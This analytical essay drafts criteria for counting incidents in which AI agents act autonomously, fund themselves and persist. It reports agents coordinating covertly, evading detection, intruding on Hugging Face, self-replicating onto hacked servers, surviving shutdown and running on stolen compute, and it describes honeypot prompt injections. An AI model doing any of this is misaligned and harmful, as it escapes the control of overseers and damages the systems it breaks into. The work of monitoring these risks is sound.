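Counting coordinated groups comes closer to what people mean by an incident, but someone has to decide which agents belong to each group. Some agents on OpenAI's message board read messages but never wrote any. Agents with identical tasks formed their own teams, and there were other, less important boards. One agent sent hundreds of assignments to others. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had at some point received work traceable to it. That is good evidence of coordination, but it came from private transcripts. A lone agent would also need separate treatment, since it has no group.

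Victims can count affected sites without a developer's help, which is an advantage, but a site count measures only how widely an agent spread its activity. An agent that left one pointless message on each of 14 wikis would count 14 times as much as the Hugging Face intrusion. A self-sustaining agent that rented a server with its own earnings without disturbing anyone would not count at all.

Counting by operation, meaning a connected series of actions, makes the Hugging Face intrusion one case both for Hugging Face, which saw a single attacker, and for the investigators, who found hundreds. It is harder to decide when the operation started. Hugging Face's timeline begins on July 9. OpenAI asked the METR and Redwood investigators to look at events from June 26, and they concentrated on those after July 7. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) starts on May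 7, when OpenAI began the training run in which agents first left messages for one another. On July 4 their activity caused an outage at OpenAI, and the company revoked the credentials they had taken and deleted the messages. Four days later a new batch of agents set up a new message board. Nobody had written a rule for deciding whether this was one operation or two.

### One event, three entries

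News events are the easiest unit to collect but the least reliable. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a public monitor of AI incidents. Each entry groups news articles under a summary labelled as AI-generated. The monitor has at least three entries for the spring 2026 takeover of the German wiki.

The summary of *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* dates the start of the event to May 2023. *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* dates it to spring 2024. Both mention more than 15,000 edits to the same site, DseWiki. The third entry, *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki*, gives no year, puts the figure at more than 18,000 messages, and adds the attack on Hugging Face. An analyst who plotted these entries by the dates in their summaries would count two takeovers of a German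 wiki, in 2023 and 2024, before the models involved existed.

The monitor can also count several events as one. A single entry from August 10, *AI Models Escape Sandboxes, Launch Cyberattacks and Breach Security* (2026), mentions escapes from controlled environments, intrusions, attempts to inject malware and phishing, and appears to combine several of the summer's events. These errors won't reliably cancel out. Duplicates are most likely when an event gets a lot of press, and merging is most likely when reporters cover events together, so both errors depend more on press coverage than on what agents do. The Loss of Control Observatory, another project that counts such events, removes duplicates by hand, but even a careful editor needs a rule for deciding when two entries describe the same event.

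### Counting operations and linking them

The draft definition uses the operation as its unit. One case is a series of actions by one AI agent, or by several connected agents, that meets the criteria for one of the two targets. Two reports belong to the same case if all of these conditions hold:

1. The same developer or operator was running the agents, or, if nobody was running them, one agent had started or copied the other.
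2. The agents exchanged messages, files or credentials, or they had the same task and acted on the same outside system.
3. No more than 30 days passed between the actions in one report and those in the other, and nobody had successfully stopped the agents in between.

The 30-day figure is a convention because agents, unlike Ebola, have no incubation period on which to base it. A later version of the case definition may need a different figure. A failed attempt to stop an agent does not end a case, and an attempt has failed if the agent restarts from its own saved files.

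Under these conditions the message board and the attack of July 8–13 are one case, because the same agents were in contact throughout and were still trying to fool the same scorer. The activity from May to July 4 is a separate case, because OpenAI had revoked the credentials and deleted the messages before the new agents started. Someone could reasonably object that OpenAI had not really stopped the behaviour, since it came back so quickly. If OpenAI's records showed that the July agents had used something left over from June, the two cases would become one. Anthropic's six runs make three cases, assuming that each incident involved a different organisation. The OECD's third entry would need splitting in two unless someone showed that the wiki agents had been in contact with those that attacked Hugging Face.

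Related but separate cases should be linked, with the type of link recorded. The strongest type is material passed from one case to another, such as stolen credentials, notes or working accounts. In the AI Security Institute's tests, for example, agents left behind accounts that later agents could reuse. Passed material should count as an epidemiological link, and so as evidence for a new case, but a shared model should not. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July experiments, and the investigators found about 1,200 on the main message board, so an agent's model is fairly weak evidence of whether it has misbehaved. A compiler should still record the model, because a pattern across many cases could matter to the model's developer.

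When nobody knows who was running the agents, the compiler should keep the reports separate until evidence connects them, and publish the number of reports next to the number of cases. Some suspected cases will then be duplicates, and the total will fall when a developer opens its records. When merging cases, the compiler should keep the earliest case number and link the others to it, so that nobody enters the event again. Each case also needs separate dates for the first known action and its discovery, which were months apart for the German wiki.

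A self-sustaining agent that copied itself to 50 servers would count as one case while the copies stayed in contact. A copy that had been out of contact with the rest for more than 30 days would become a new case, linked to the old one, because shutting down the others might no longer affect it.

A developer could exploit this unit, because if it let thousands of agents talk to one another for a year without stopping them, everything they did together would count as one case. Every entry should therefore also state its size in other units, much as Scientific American does when it reports that the AI Security Institute found 19 actions in 10 of 122 runs. The entry for Hugging Face would list one case, with about 700 running copies, two models, one company breached and 17,613 recovered actions.

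## Writing the criterion for autonomy

Both of the draft's targets involve an AI agent acting on its own, so the first criterion has to establish that one did. Anyone investigating a suspicious login or a strange post has to determine whether a language model was choosing the actions and whether a human was directing it. Most of the published evidence bears on only one of these questions, and people easily mistake proof that a model chose the actions for proof that no human was directing it.

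### A model's choices and a human's orders

In September 2025 Anthropic found that a group it called GTG-1002 was using Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to attack about 30 organisations. Anthropic had high confidence that the Chinese state was sponsoring the group. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), in a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, put the agents' share of the work at 80–90%. A model therefore chose most of the actions, but people had started the campaign and wanted its results. A victim with only its own server logs might have found good evidence that a model was involved but no sign of the group using it.

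People can also direct an agent by writing its instructions in advance. Moltbook, a social network meant only for AI agents, opened in January 2026. Most of its agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source harness that loads a set of text files describing the agent's personality, memories and routine. *When Agents Talk* (2026) points out that a person can use these files to set an agent up for spam or manipulation, so harmful posts need not reflect any intention of the agent's own, even though the model composes them.

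Instructions can be much looser than that. *Let's Build Together* (Trent, 2026) describes an agent working through a list of targets at three in the morning because someone "gave it a goal and walked away". Whether this amounts to direction depends on the goal. An owner who told an agent to attack the servers on a list directed the attack, even if he was asleep when it happened. OpenAI's staff set their agents to work on a hacking benchmark, which was not an instruction to break into Hugging Face.

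Autonomy in the general sense, with no human directing each step, is too generous a test for a case definition, because the agent that obeys a bank robber would pass it. The draft criterion is stricter and has two parts:

1. Model choice: a language model chose the reported actions in response to what it found along the way.
2. No human direction: nobody chose or approved those actions at the time, or had given instructions that called for them.

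The compiler answers yes, no or unknown to each part and records the evidence for each separately. "Unknown" will often be the right answer for human direction, because failing to find a human directing the agent doesn't establish that there wasn't one.

### Palisade's two-tier honeypot

A honeypot is a decoy server that its owner leaves open to attackers in order to log what they do. In late 2024 Palisade Research, an AI safety group, used one to look for AI agents among the millions of ordinary attacks that reach any exposed server. In *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2025) describe modifying Cowrie, a program that imitates a weakly protected server, and running it at 10 internet addresses in various countries. To attract attackers, they gave it domain names that suggested government defence work and listed it on search engines that hackers use.

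The first test was a prompt injection, which is text planted where a model will read it to change what the model does. Reworr and Volkov put such text in the login banner, in the output of common commands and in some of the files. One banner asked "LLM" to enter a made-up command before doing anything else. Following another injection required knowing the name of the first US president. Ordinary attack software runs its script and ignores English sentences.

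A human attacker could also read the message and obey it, so Palisade's second test measured how quickly the visitor replied. In trials before the launch, agents built on GPT-4o typically replied within 1.7 seconds, while human testers needed several seconds to read and type. Speed alone could not have identified AI agents, because most ordinary bots were just as fast. Palisade called a visitor that passed the injection test a "potential" AI agent and one that passed both tests a "confirmed" one. This is an early case definition for AI agents, with a written rule for each of its two tiers.

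Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot* recorded 8,130,731 hacking attempts and eight potential agents in about three months. By December 2025 its dashboard showed 16,629,593 interactions and 14 potential agents, three of them confirmed. The 14 potential agents are 14 attempts from seven internet addresses, and six of the attempts came from two almost identical addresses. They might represent seven or fewer operations.

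A count this low is very sensitive to error. If one ordinary interaction in a million passed the injection test by accident, 16.6 million interactions would produce about 17 false detections, which is more than the dashboard's total. Reworr and Volkov did not report an error rate. They acknowledge that skilled attackers may target better-protected systems that the decoys don't resemble. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) notes that developers increasingly train models to resist prompt injection, which the first test relies on. The low count is therefore poor evidence that few AI agents were attacking servers in 2025.

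Two sessions illustrate the tiers. In one, the attacker followed the planted instructions but often took more than 10 seconds between commands. Reworr and Volkov thought this was probably a human, though they couldn't exclude a slow agent. Under their rules, it was only a potential case. In the other, the attacker followed the instructions with a median response time of 1.7 seconds and passed both tests. Reworr and Volkov then tried and failed to make it reveal its system prompt, the standing instructions from whoever had set it up.

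The system prompt was the only part of the design that could have provided evidence about human direction. Without it, a confirmed agent might be working for a criminal, a student or a security company, or it might have escaped somebody's control. In every case a model would read the same banner and could reply at the same speed. The agent's internet address shows where a server is, but not who launched the agent or why. If the error rate is low, passing both tests is good evidence that a model was choosing the agent's actions, but it doesn't show whether a person was directing the agent.

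### Timing on Moltbook

Within days of Moltbook's launch, news stories reported that its agents had become conscious, founded a religion and turned against humanity. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) searched 226,938 posts and 447,043 comments by 55,932 accounts over fourteen days for signs that people had been prompting the agents behind these stories.

The method relies on OpenClaw's "heartbeat", a timer that wakes an agent at set intervals, which Li took to be four hours or more on Moltbook. An agent left to itself should post fairly evenly. An owner who tells it to post whenever he has an idea will break the rhythm. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation, or CoV:

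CoV = standard deviation of the gaps between posts ÷ average gap

Suppose an account makes five posts, with gaps of 3, 4, 4 and 5 hours. The average gap is 4 hours and the standard deviation, the typical distance from that average, is about 0.7 hours. Dividing the standard deviation by the average gives a CoV of 0.18. Another account has gaps of 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 14 hours. Its average is also 4 hours, but its standard deviation is about 5.8 hours, so its CoV is 1.44. Because the CoV is relative to the average gap, it can be used to compare agents on hourly and six-hourly schedules.

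Li sorted the accounts into five classes:

| CoV | Class | Accounts | Share of those sorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | Very regular | 584 | 5.9% |
| 0.3–0.5 | Regular | 926 | 9.4% |
| 0.5–1.0 | Mixed | 2,941 | 29.9% |
| 1.0–2.0 | Irregular | 3,722 | 37.8% |
| Above 2.0 | Very irregular | 1,665 | 16.9% |

Li treated accounts with a CoV below 0.5 as autonomous (15.3%) and those with a CoV above 1.0 as human-influenced (54.8%). These percentages cover only the 9,838 accounts that had posted at least five times, and exclude the other 82%. Li left comments out of the CoV because an agent may comment at any moment when another account mentions it.

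For each of six viral stories, Li found the earliest post or comment containing certain keywords and looked up its author's CoV. Li also compared how common the topic was before and after Moltbook's shutdown. A security breach had forced Moltbook offline on January 31, and when it returned on February 3, owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Li classed a story as probably human-driven if its first author had a CoV above 1.0, or if the topic became less than half as common after the restart.

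Five of the stories met this rule. Claims of consciousness, a crustacean-themed religion called Crustafarianism and the promotion of cryptocurrencies all began with irregular accounts. Anti-human manifestos began with a mixed account (CoV 0.881) but fell from 0.43% of posts to 0.06%. Li made an exception for the fifth story, agents' habit of writing about "my human", and attributed it to topics that Moltbook had suggested. The evidence on the sixth story, about secret languages, was unclear. No story began with a clearly regular account, and Li concluded that the viral stories were "overwhelmingly human-driven".

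Evidence unrelated to timing makes that conclusion plausible. Li cites researchers at the security company Wiz, who found that about 17,000 human accounts were behind the 1.5 million agents Moltbook claimed to have. The news site 404 Media found that the exposed database let people post as any agent.

Timing revealed coordination between accounts, but not who operated them. Four accounts produced 32% of all comments in the first part of the study, nearly all on February 5, and when two or more commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Li infers a single human operator, but also found that the four accounts' comments were unusually varied and allows that there may have been several operators.

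### Where the timing method fails

The CoV is much weaker evidence about any particular account. Li gives the length of the shutdown as 44 hours, but the stated start and end times are about 68 hours apart. Suppose an agent posts exactly every four hours, and its record has nine gaps of 4 hours and one of 68. Its average gap is 10.4 hours with a standard deviation of 19.2 hours, so its CoV is 1.85 and it would be classed as "irregular". Even if it kept to its schedule for the rest of the two weeks, its CoV would be about 1.6. Li removed gaps of less than a second but describes no adjustment for the shutdown. Unless Li made one, a perfectly punctual agent that was active before and after the shutdown would have been classed as human-influenced.

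Mentions of "my human" fell by a factor of 3.9 after the shutdown, a larger drop than in three of the four supposedly human-driven stories, even though Li attributes the phrase to the platform's instructions. A fall in popularity therefore doesn't show that humans were prompting a topic. Some of these topics may have been fads.

Li did not know, for any account, whether its owner was prompting it, and so could not check the classes directly. The paper contradicts itself on the main check, the order in which accounts returned after the restart. In one passage, human-operated agents returned first, with irregular accounts making up 87.7% of those that posted in the first six hours. In another, scheduled agents resumed before their owners re-engaged. Li also examined promotional content and the type of Twitter account behind an agent as possible signs of human influence, but neither was significantly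 associated with timing. Li wrote the paper in under three weeks with extensive help from AI tools, and warns that errors may remain.

Later work on Moltbook confirms that software can be very irregular. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, examined the 100 most active accounts that were still running near the end of a 40-day period. Using a cutoff of 0.7, they classed 99 as irregular, yet the busiest account had performed 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds. They also describe the heartbeat as firing every 30 minutes, not every four hours. Their selection of accounts included comments, which Li left out, so the study does not directly test Li's classes.

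Li traces the consciousness story to a post about "error correction" in several fields, which appears to be the work of an agent called Dominus. Lewis (2026), in *Autoreflection*, reports that Dominus published a 601-character comment that same night, 0.43 seconds after its previous one, which is faster than any human could type. Li could still be right about Dominus, because its owner may have told it what to discuss and left the posting to software. Lewis goes too far in writing that the similar timing of three other agents can "rule out human puppeteering". The timing rules out a human typing the comments, but someone could still have told the agents what to post.

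### Grading the evidence

The draft grades five kinds of evidence separately for each part of the criterion. For model choice, the alternatives to rule out are a human at the keyboard and an ordinary script. For human direction, the alternatives are orders given at the time and instructions written beforehand. Evidence is weak if it rules out neither alternative, moderate if it rules out one or is only partly reliable against both, and strong if it reliably rules out both.

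| Evidence | Model choice | No human direction | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-description | Weak | Weak | A person is playing a role, or the owner wrote the agent's persona |
| Timing | Moderate if too fast or too regular for a person | Moderate if regular day and night for a week | An ordinary script is running on a timer |
| Adaptive behaviour | Moderate | Weak | A skilled human is doing the work |
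| Infrastructure traces | Moderate | Weak | Somebody has sent an AI assistant on an errand |
| Developer records | Strong | Strong if they cover the whole operation, otherwise moderate | A person gave the orders through another service |

Self-description is unreliable because bots can pose as AI agents and agents can hide what they are. Pogorelec (2026), in *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans*, reports that bots posing as AI agents made 414,210 visits to one online marketplace to test stolen passwords, while a real agent passed itself off as a desktop browser. Joining a site for agents is also a kind of self-description. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026), another study of Moltbook, did not independently check that every account was non-human, so it limits its findings to text that looks as if an agent wrote it. The email that Schneier received also counts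 as weak evidence, as does anything the agents on the German wiki wrote about themselves.

Lewis argues that posting on the exact half-hour, day and night for a week, can establish that an account is automated, but uneven posting can't establish that a human is behind it. An agent may run early because someone mentioned it, retry after reaching a usage limit, or go silent because its owner closed a laptop. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) describes Moltbook agents that its researchers scheduled to run every 20 minutes, restarting by hand any sessions that hit technical limits. An outsider could have mistaken this maintenance for human prompting. The regular sessions followed a seven-step routine that the researchers had written, so regular timing didn't mean the agents had no instructions. The draft therefore ignores irregular timing.

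Adaptive behaviour means responding sensibly to something that no script could have anticipated, such as the question about the first president. Mittelsteadt and colleagues contrast agents, which can change their approach at every step, with botnets and worms, which follow the same plan on every machine they infect. But human hackers adapt too, so adaptive behaviour doesn't rule out a human operator. Some programs also fall between a script and an agent. In June 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team documented LAMEHUG, malware that gets commands from a language model while it runs. Even if writing those commands counts as the model choosing its actions, LAMEHUG would fail on human direction, because Russian state-sponsored hackers had deployed it against Ukrainian targets.

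Infrastructure traces are the technical details a program leaves when it connects to a server, including the encryption settings it offers and the way it describes its browser. Together they form a "fingerprint". In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) had six web agents visit test sites and could distinguish each one from humans and from the other agents. Their examples of legitimate human traffic came from their own computers, so the human sample was narrow.

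*Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) added mouse movements, typing and the timing of requests. Its classifier identified six agents, human visitors and traditional web crawlers with 100% accuracy, but did considerably worse when it had only three requests. Three of the six agents ran on the same model, GPT-5.4-mini, and the classifier could still tell them apart, so the traces must partly reflect the harness. Fingerprinting gets only a moderate grade on model choice because both studies used a small set of known agents, and an unfamiliar agent may match none of them. It is weak on human direction because even a perfect fingerprint of the software would not have revealed that the researchers had launched every agent themselves.

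Developer records are the only evidence likely to settle both parts. They can include the model's reasoning, the instructions a person gave and any later messages from that person. In their report on the Hugging Face intrusion, Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. This matters because a company could otherwise release only the records that make it look good. Account data may also show who was paying for the computing, but that is evidence for the separate criterion of self-funding.

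Even complete records from one company may cover only part of an operation. Mittelsteadt and colleagues mention an intrusion into Mexican government and water utility systems, discovered in February 2026, in which the attackers used both OpenAI's models and Claude. In a case like that, one company's logs might show an agent working for hours without human instructions because the human was giving them through the other company's model. The draft grades such records as moderate on human direction until someone has checked the other company's logs. If the agent runs on a downloaded model on a private computer, the model's developer has no logs, and the answer on human direction will usually stay "unknown" unless investigators obtain the computer.

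## Writing the criteria for self-funding and persistence

The owner of a misbehaving agent can normally stop it by switching it off or by no longer paying for its computers. When agents being tested at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) targeted outsiders in July 2026, staff contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. They could act that fast because the agents were running on AISI's own systems.

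An agent needs both self-funding and persistence to keep running without an owner. One with plenty of money but only a single rented server stops when the hosting company closes that server, while one that can survive a shutdown but has no income lasts only until somebody stops paying the bill.

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) credits METR with introducing the "rogue replication" threat model in November 2024. That model paired self-funding with persistence by treating agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat. Besides describing how harm could come about, as a threat model does, a case definition has to specify what evidence would show that it has.

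### What replication tests have measured

AISI built *RepliBench* to measure whether models could do what the threat model describes. Its 20 groups of tasks separately test four capabilities: obtaining a model's weights, copying the agent onto new computers, obtaining money or computing power, and keeping access to those computers while evading human control. The tests run in a sealed environment, often with imitation payment companies and cloud providers. The best of the first seven models tested had a better than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 groups, and on nine groups in their hardest versions. Every model failed an imitation of the identity checks that banks use.

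Scores then rose quickly. On the 11 evaluations covered in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models exceeded 60%. Models were best at obtaining money and computing power, and worse at copying themselves and keeping access. If that pattern holds outside the laboratory, investigators will encounter agents that can fund themselves before they encounter agents that nobody can shut down. AISI warns, however, that the tasks are simplified, so a model that passes them all might still fail in the real world, though one that fails them probably can't replicate. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still described persistence as shown only in certain laboratory settings.

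In May, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, the group behind the honeypot, tested the whole process at once. They told models to break into a server and set up a working copy of a language model and its harness on it. Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small model that anyone can download, succeeded in 16 of 48 runs (33%). The Claude and GPT models could not copy their own weights, which their developers keep private, so they copied Qwen's. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 29 of 36 runs (81%), compared with two of 36 for Opus 4, which Anthropic had released nine months earlier.

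These rates exclude runs where the model refused. That is reasonable for measuring what a model can do, but less useful for estimating how often it would succeed. GPT-5.4 succeeded in 33% of the runs where it cooperated, but in 15% of all its runs.

In another test, Qwen3.6-27B started on a machine in Canada and copied itself to machines in the US, Finland and India, one after another. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes from a single prompt, and then the researchers ended the experiment. The targets were easy because each had one simple weakness, no defences and the powerful graphics chips (GPUs) needed to run a model, and the researchers had supplied the address. Air and colleagues think that finding suitable servers on the open internet is probably the main obstacle. None of these copies would be a case under the draft definition, because Palisade had asked for them and had provided every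 machine. AISI has reported no spontaneous attempts at replication in its own evaluations.

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes a similar test in an isolated network, using a model small enough to run on one GPU. Individual attacks often failed, but existing copies kept retrying difficult targets until an attack succeeded. Rogue AI Agent Tracker's *Week ending June 12* (2026), a summary written by GPT 5.5, reports that the worm spread to an average of 20.4 of 33 machines in seven-day runs. Nobody was trying to clean the machines during these runs, so the test gives little idea of how well the copies would survive against a determined defender.

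Developers have made replication a lower priority. Air and colleagues note that Anthropic once listed it among the capabilities that would trigger stronger safeguards, but removed it in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category that no longer affects whether a model can be released. A compiler therefore can't count on either company to publish regular measurements.

### Grades of self-funding

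The draft has four grades:

| Grade | What the evidence must show |
|---|---|
| 1. Spends money a person supplied | The agent made payments from funds that its owner or a supporter provided |
| 2. Earns money for a person | The agent's work brought in money, but a person controls the account |
| 3. Pays for its own computing power | The agent controls the funds and has used them to pay for the computers or model it runs on, or it runs on computing power it took without permission |
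| 4. Covers its running costs | For 90 days in a row, the agent's own income or the computing power it took met all its needs |

Having a wallet does not qualify an agent for any grade. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of both fields, criticises companies that claim a cryptocurrency wallet makes an agent autonomous. The wallet lets the agent pay without asking a human each time, but the operator can still shut down its model or its servers. The word "wallet" is also used loosely. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the security of agents that buy and sell, uses it to include payment credentials delegated to the agent, so an agent using its owner's account could be described as having a wallet.

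From grade 3 upwards, the criteria depend on who can withdraw the money. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways a developer might share an agent's earnings. If the two share one wallet, the developer can stop the agent by emptying the wallet, so the draft would give that agent grade 2 however much it earned. If the agent instead keeps a private wallet for its running costs and sends the developer part of any surplus, it could reach grade 4, because the developer could not cut off its funds.

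*AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline*, a fictional scenario, describes about 100,000 rogue AIs by November 2026. Most of them earn money, and many send it to the people who launched them. Nothing documented comes close to that number, but an agent can be out of control and still send somebody money, as in the scenario.

Stolen computing power needs its own rule because the agent receives no bill for it. When an agent runs on a hijacked server, the victim pays for what it uses. The agent reaches grade 3 immediately, and grade 4 if it keeps running for 90 days.

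Gifts are harder to classify. A gift counts as income if it comes from a stranger, but not if it comes from the agent's owner. In AISI's tests, models had some success at persuading simulated people to give them money. Someone who gives the agent money whenever it runs low is acting as its owner, even if they call themselves a donor, so their money doesn't count as income.

The design in *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) shows why a positive balance isn't enough to establish self-funding. The agent's identity is a cryptographic key on a blockchain, a public ledger. A patron originally paid the agent's bills. In an extended version, the software deducts a charge from the agent's account in every cycle and blocks the cycle if the balance is too low. This shows that the agent is solvent, but the patron could keep refilling the account indefinitely. The agent also doesn't choose to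 pay the charge, so the agent wouldn't reach even grade 1.

### A monthly budget

Qu and colleagues consider an agent self-funding when its expected revenue over some period at least equals its costs:

revenue ≥ model use + outside tools + hosting + transaction fees + failed attempts

One agent reportedly published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, a rate of about $857 per 30-day month. The model MiniMax M2.5 reportedly costs about $1 an hour to run in some configurations, or $720 for a month of continuous running.

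An agent could instead rent GPUs and run its own copy of a model. Air and colleagues give prices of $1–2 an hour for the single A100 chip that Qwen3.6-27B needs, and $5–8 for the two H100 chips that a larger Qwen model needs. The amounts below for a small server, tools, fees and failed attempts are invented.

| Monthly item | Pays for MiniMax M2.5 by the hour | Runs a small model on one A100 | Runs a larger model on two H100s |
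|---|---|---|---|
| Income | $857 | $857 | $857 |
| Model or GPU rental | $720 | $720–1,440 | $3,600–5,760 |
| Small server | $40 | Included | Included |
| Outside tools | $30 | $30 | $30 |
| Transaction fees | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| Failed attempts | $72 | Included | Included |
| Balance | −$15 | +$97 to −$623 | −$2,783 to −$4,943 |

The first agent is so close to breaking even that one good or bad day could determine its grade. The agent with the larger model would need more than four times the income even at the lowest rental price, although no model company could cut off its access. The income estimate is also optimistic, because it assumes the blogging agent could repeat one successful week indefinitely.

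An agent can also lower its costs by running less. One that runs for six hours a day needs only $180 worth of MiniMax M2.5. An agent that did nothing for 90 days would have no costs, and so would meet a requirement to cover them. The draft therefore requires the agent to have run its model and taken some outside action in every week of the period.

The 90-day period is a convention. It covers about three monthly bills, so one lucky week is less likely to put an agent in the top grade. The criterion has to exclude any starting balance, because an agent with $5,000 from its owner could pay the first column's costs for more than five months without earning anything.

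Unsold investments don't count either. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (2026) examined 11 treasuries, or pools of funds, attached to investment agents on the Solana blockchain. The treasuries had more than $30 million in paper gains, while people who had bought the associated tokens had lost a total of $191.7 million. An agent might not be able to sell such holdings for anything close to their listed value, so only money that has been used to pay a bill counts towards grade 4.

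### Agents that already handle money

Companies are building products for agents at grade 1. In August 2026 the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare announced a pair of wallets, described in 爱范儿's *AI终于能自己花钱了，曾让半个互联网崩溃的公司，给Agent做了个支付宝* (2026). A person controls the main wallet and gives the agent a second one holding a limited amount, perhaps $10. At launch, customers could only reserve a name, and the payment features were to follow.

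Rogue AI Agent Tracker lists two less clear-cut examples: an agent that rented too many Amazon cloud servers for a network scan, and a group called Andon FM that ran radio stations, had bank accounts and looked for sponsors. The entries are only a line long, so they are leads rather than proof. As Qu and colleagues point out, agents lack the legal identity that ordinary banking requires, so a bank account suggests that a person or company opened it.

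| Agent | Highest grade the evidence supports | Who could probably have stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| Any agent using Cloudflare's limited wallet | 1, once the payment features open | The person with the main wallet |
| The agent that rented Amazon servers | 1, provisionally | The holder of the Amazon account, or Amazon |
| Andon FM's radio agents | 1, provisionally, or 2 if a sponsor paid | Whoever opened the accounts and ran the stations |
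| The blogging agent | 2, assuming a person held the account | Its owner, while the publishing platform could have cut off its income |
| Agents attached to the 11 Solana treasuries | Unknown | Their developers |

The Solana agents are graded "unknown" because *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* could not use public data to reliably distinguish an agent's trades from a human's. It also found that most of the agents it surveyed did not trade autonomously.

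None of this evidence supports grade 3. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) classifies work on agents and blockchains, and agents that fund themselves from blockchain revenue fall in one of its emptiest categories. However, such a survey would miss an agent running on stolen computing power, because that agent would not need a blockchain.

### Grades of persistence

The four grades of persistence are:

| Grade | What the evidence must show |
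|---|---|
| 1. Survives the end of a session | A later run continued from notes, files or credentials that an earlier run had saved |
| 2. Restarts after an ordinary fault | The agent ran again after a crash, reboot or network failure without anyone restarting it |
| 3. Continues after a deliberate shutdown attempt | Someone entitled to stop the agent tried to do so, and it acted again afterwards |
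| 4. Moves beyond the owner's control | A working copy runs on infrastructure that the owner cannot switch off |

An agent could copy itself to someone else's server before anyone has tried to stop it, and so meet the criteria for grade 4 but not grade 3. The compiler should therefore mark each grade separately as yes, no or unknown, and do the same for self-funding.

Grades 1 and 2 are common in useful software. In *OpenLife* (2026), a long-running experiment, agents ran at intervals, starting each time with no memory and reading a diary from their earlier runs. One agent addressed a note "To the next self who wakes up". The agents could continue a project across many sessions, but the researchers controlled the timer, once lengthened the interval, and could have ended the experiment by not running the agents again. Restarting after a fault is similarly unremarkable, since operators often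 set up servers to restart programs automatically.

Grade 3 depends on a deliberate attempt, which requires a person, or a system that a person has set up for the purpose, to target the agent itself. In a test described in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), an agent was assigned to keep a service running smoothly while an automatic process regularly scaled down the services the agent had set up. An agent that replaced the lost capacity would be doing what its operator wanted, so the draft would give it grade 2.

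If an operator stops one copy of an agent but doesn't know about a second, the second doesn't count as having survived a shutdown attempt. The record should therefore list the processes, accounts and credentials that the operator tried to disable. Grade 3 requires one of these, or something started from the agent's own saved files, to become active again without human help. On present evidence, the new message board that appeared at OpenAI in July, four days after the company had cleared the old one, does not meet this test, because OpenAI had launched the new agents itself.

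Grade 4 requires more than a copied file. Air and colleagues counted a copy only when it answered requests. Claude Opus 4.5 transferred the weights in 32 of the 37 runs in which it cooperated, but only six of those runs ended with a working copy. Counting transferred weights would have given more than five times as many successes.

An agent can also move its harness and notes to a new server while still using a commercial model over the internet. Its owner may have lost control of it, but the company supplying the model could still cut it off. Under the draft, this is grade 4 only if the owner cannot cancel the agent's access to the model. The entry should name any company that still can.

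### How long to watch

After a shutdown attempt, an operator has to decide how long a silence must last before the attempt counts as successful. If the agent acts at random moments, the chance that it is still running but has done nothing visible is:

chance of silence = e^(−days watched ÷ average days between actions)

An agent that acts once a week on average has about a 1.4% chance of staying quiet for 30 days, while one that acts once a month has a 37% chance. The chance of staying quiet for three times the average gap is about 5% in either case. The draft therefore requires a quiet period of 30 days or three times the agent's previous average gap, whichever is longer. If an agent runs on a fixed timer, a few missed sessions are better evidence than the formula, but the same minimum applies because a fault could have stopped the timer temporarily.

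The formula assumes that the agent keeps behaving as it did before. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), which proposes looking for loss of control in public sources, predicts that agents' early attempts to gain resources will leave obvious traces. It also warns that more capable agents may slow their activity to avoid detection. After the waiting period, the compiler can close the case as "no known activity", and should reopen it if the agent reappears.

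Qu and colleagues argue that a family of copies persists when new ones start faster than people remove them, so it isn't enough to know that some copies have survived. Suppose there are 40 copies and defenders remove ten a week. If eight new ones start each week, the family will die out in 20 weeks, but if 12 start, it will grow. The totals after one week would be 38 and 42, which an investigator could easily confuse, but after four weeks they would be 32 and 48. The compiler should record the number of copies at the start and end of the observation period.

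An agent can copy itself faster than companies usually detect an intrusion. Each replication in Palisade's tests took 30–60 minutes, while Air and colleagues cite a median detection time of ten days. These figures don't include the time an agent would need to find each new target.

### Persistent agents and abandoned scripts

A forgotten script fails the criterion for autonomy no matter how long it keeps restarting, because no model is choosing its actions. An abandoned agent is harder to classify. Its model still chooses what to do, but its owner has lost interest, and an old balance or a forgotten payment card still covers the bill. To an outsider, it may look exactly like an agent that operates without an owner.

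The simplest way to tell a persistent agent from one that is merely abandoned is to try to stop it. The compiler can ask the hosting company to suspend the account, and if the agent never acts again, it was abandoned but not persistent at grade 3. Until somebody tries, the answer for grade 3 is "unknown", even if the agent has been running for two years, because its age shows only that nobody has intervened.

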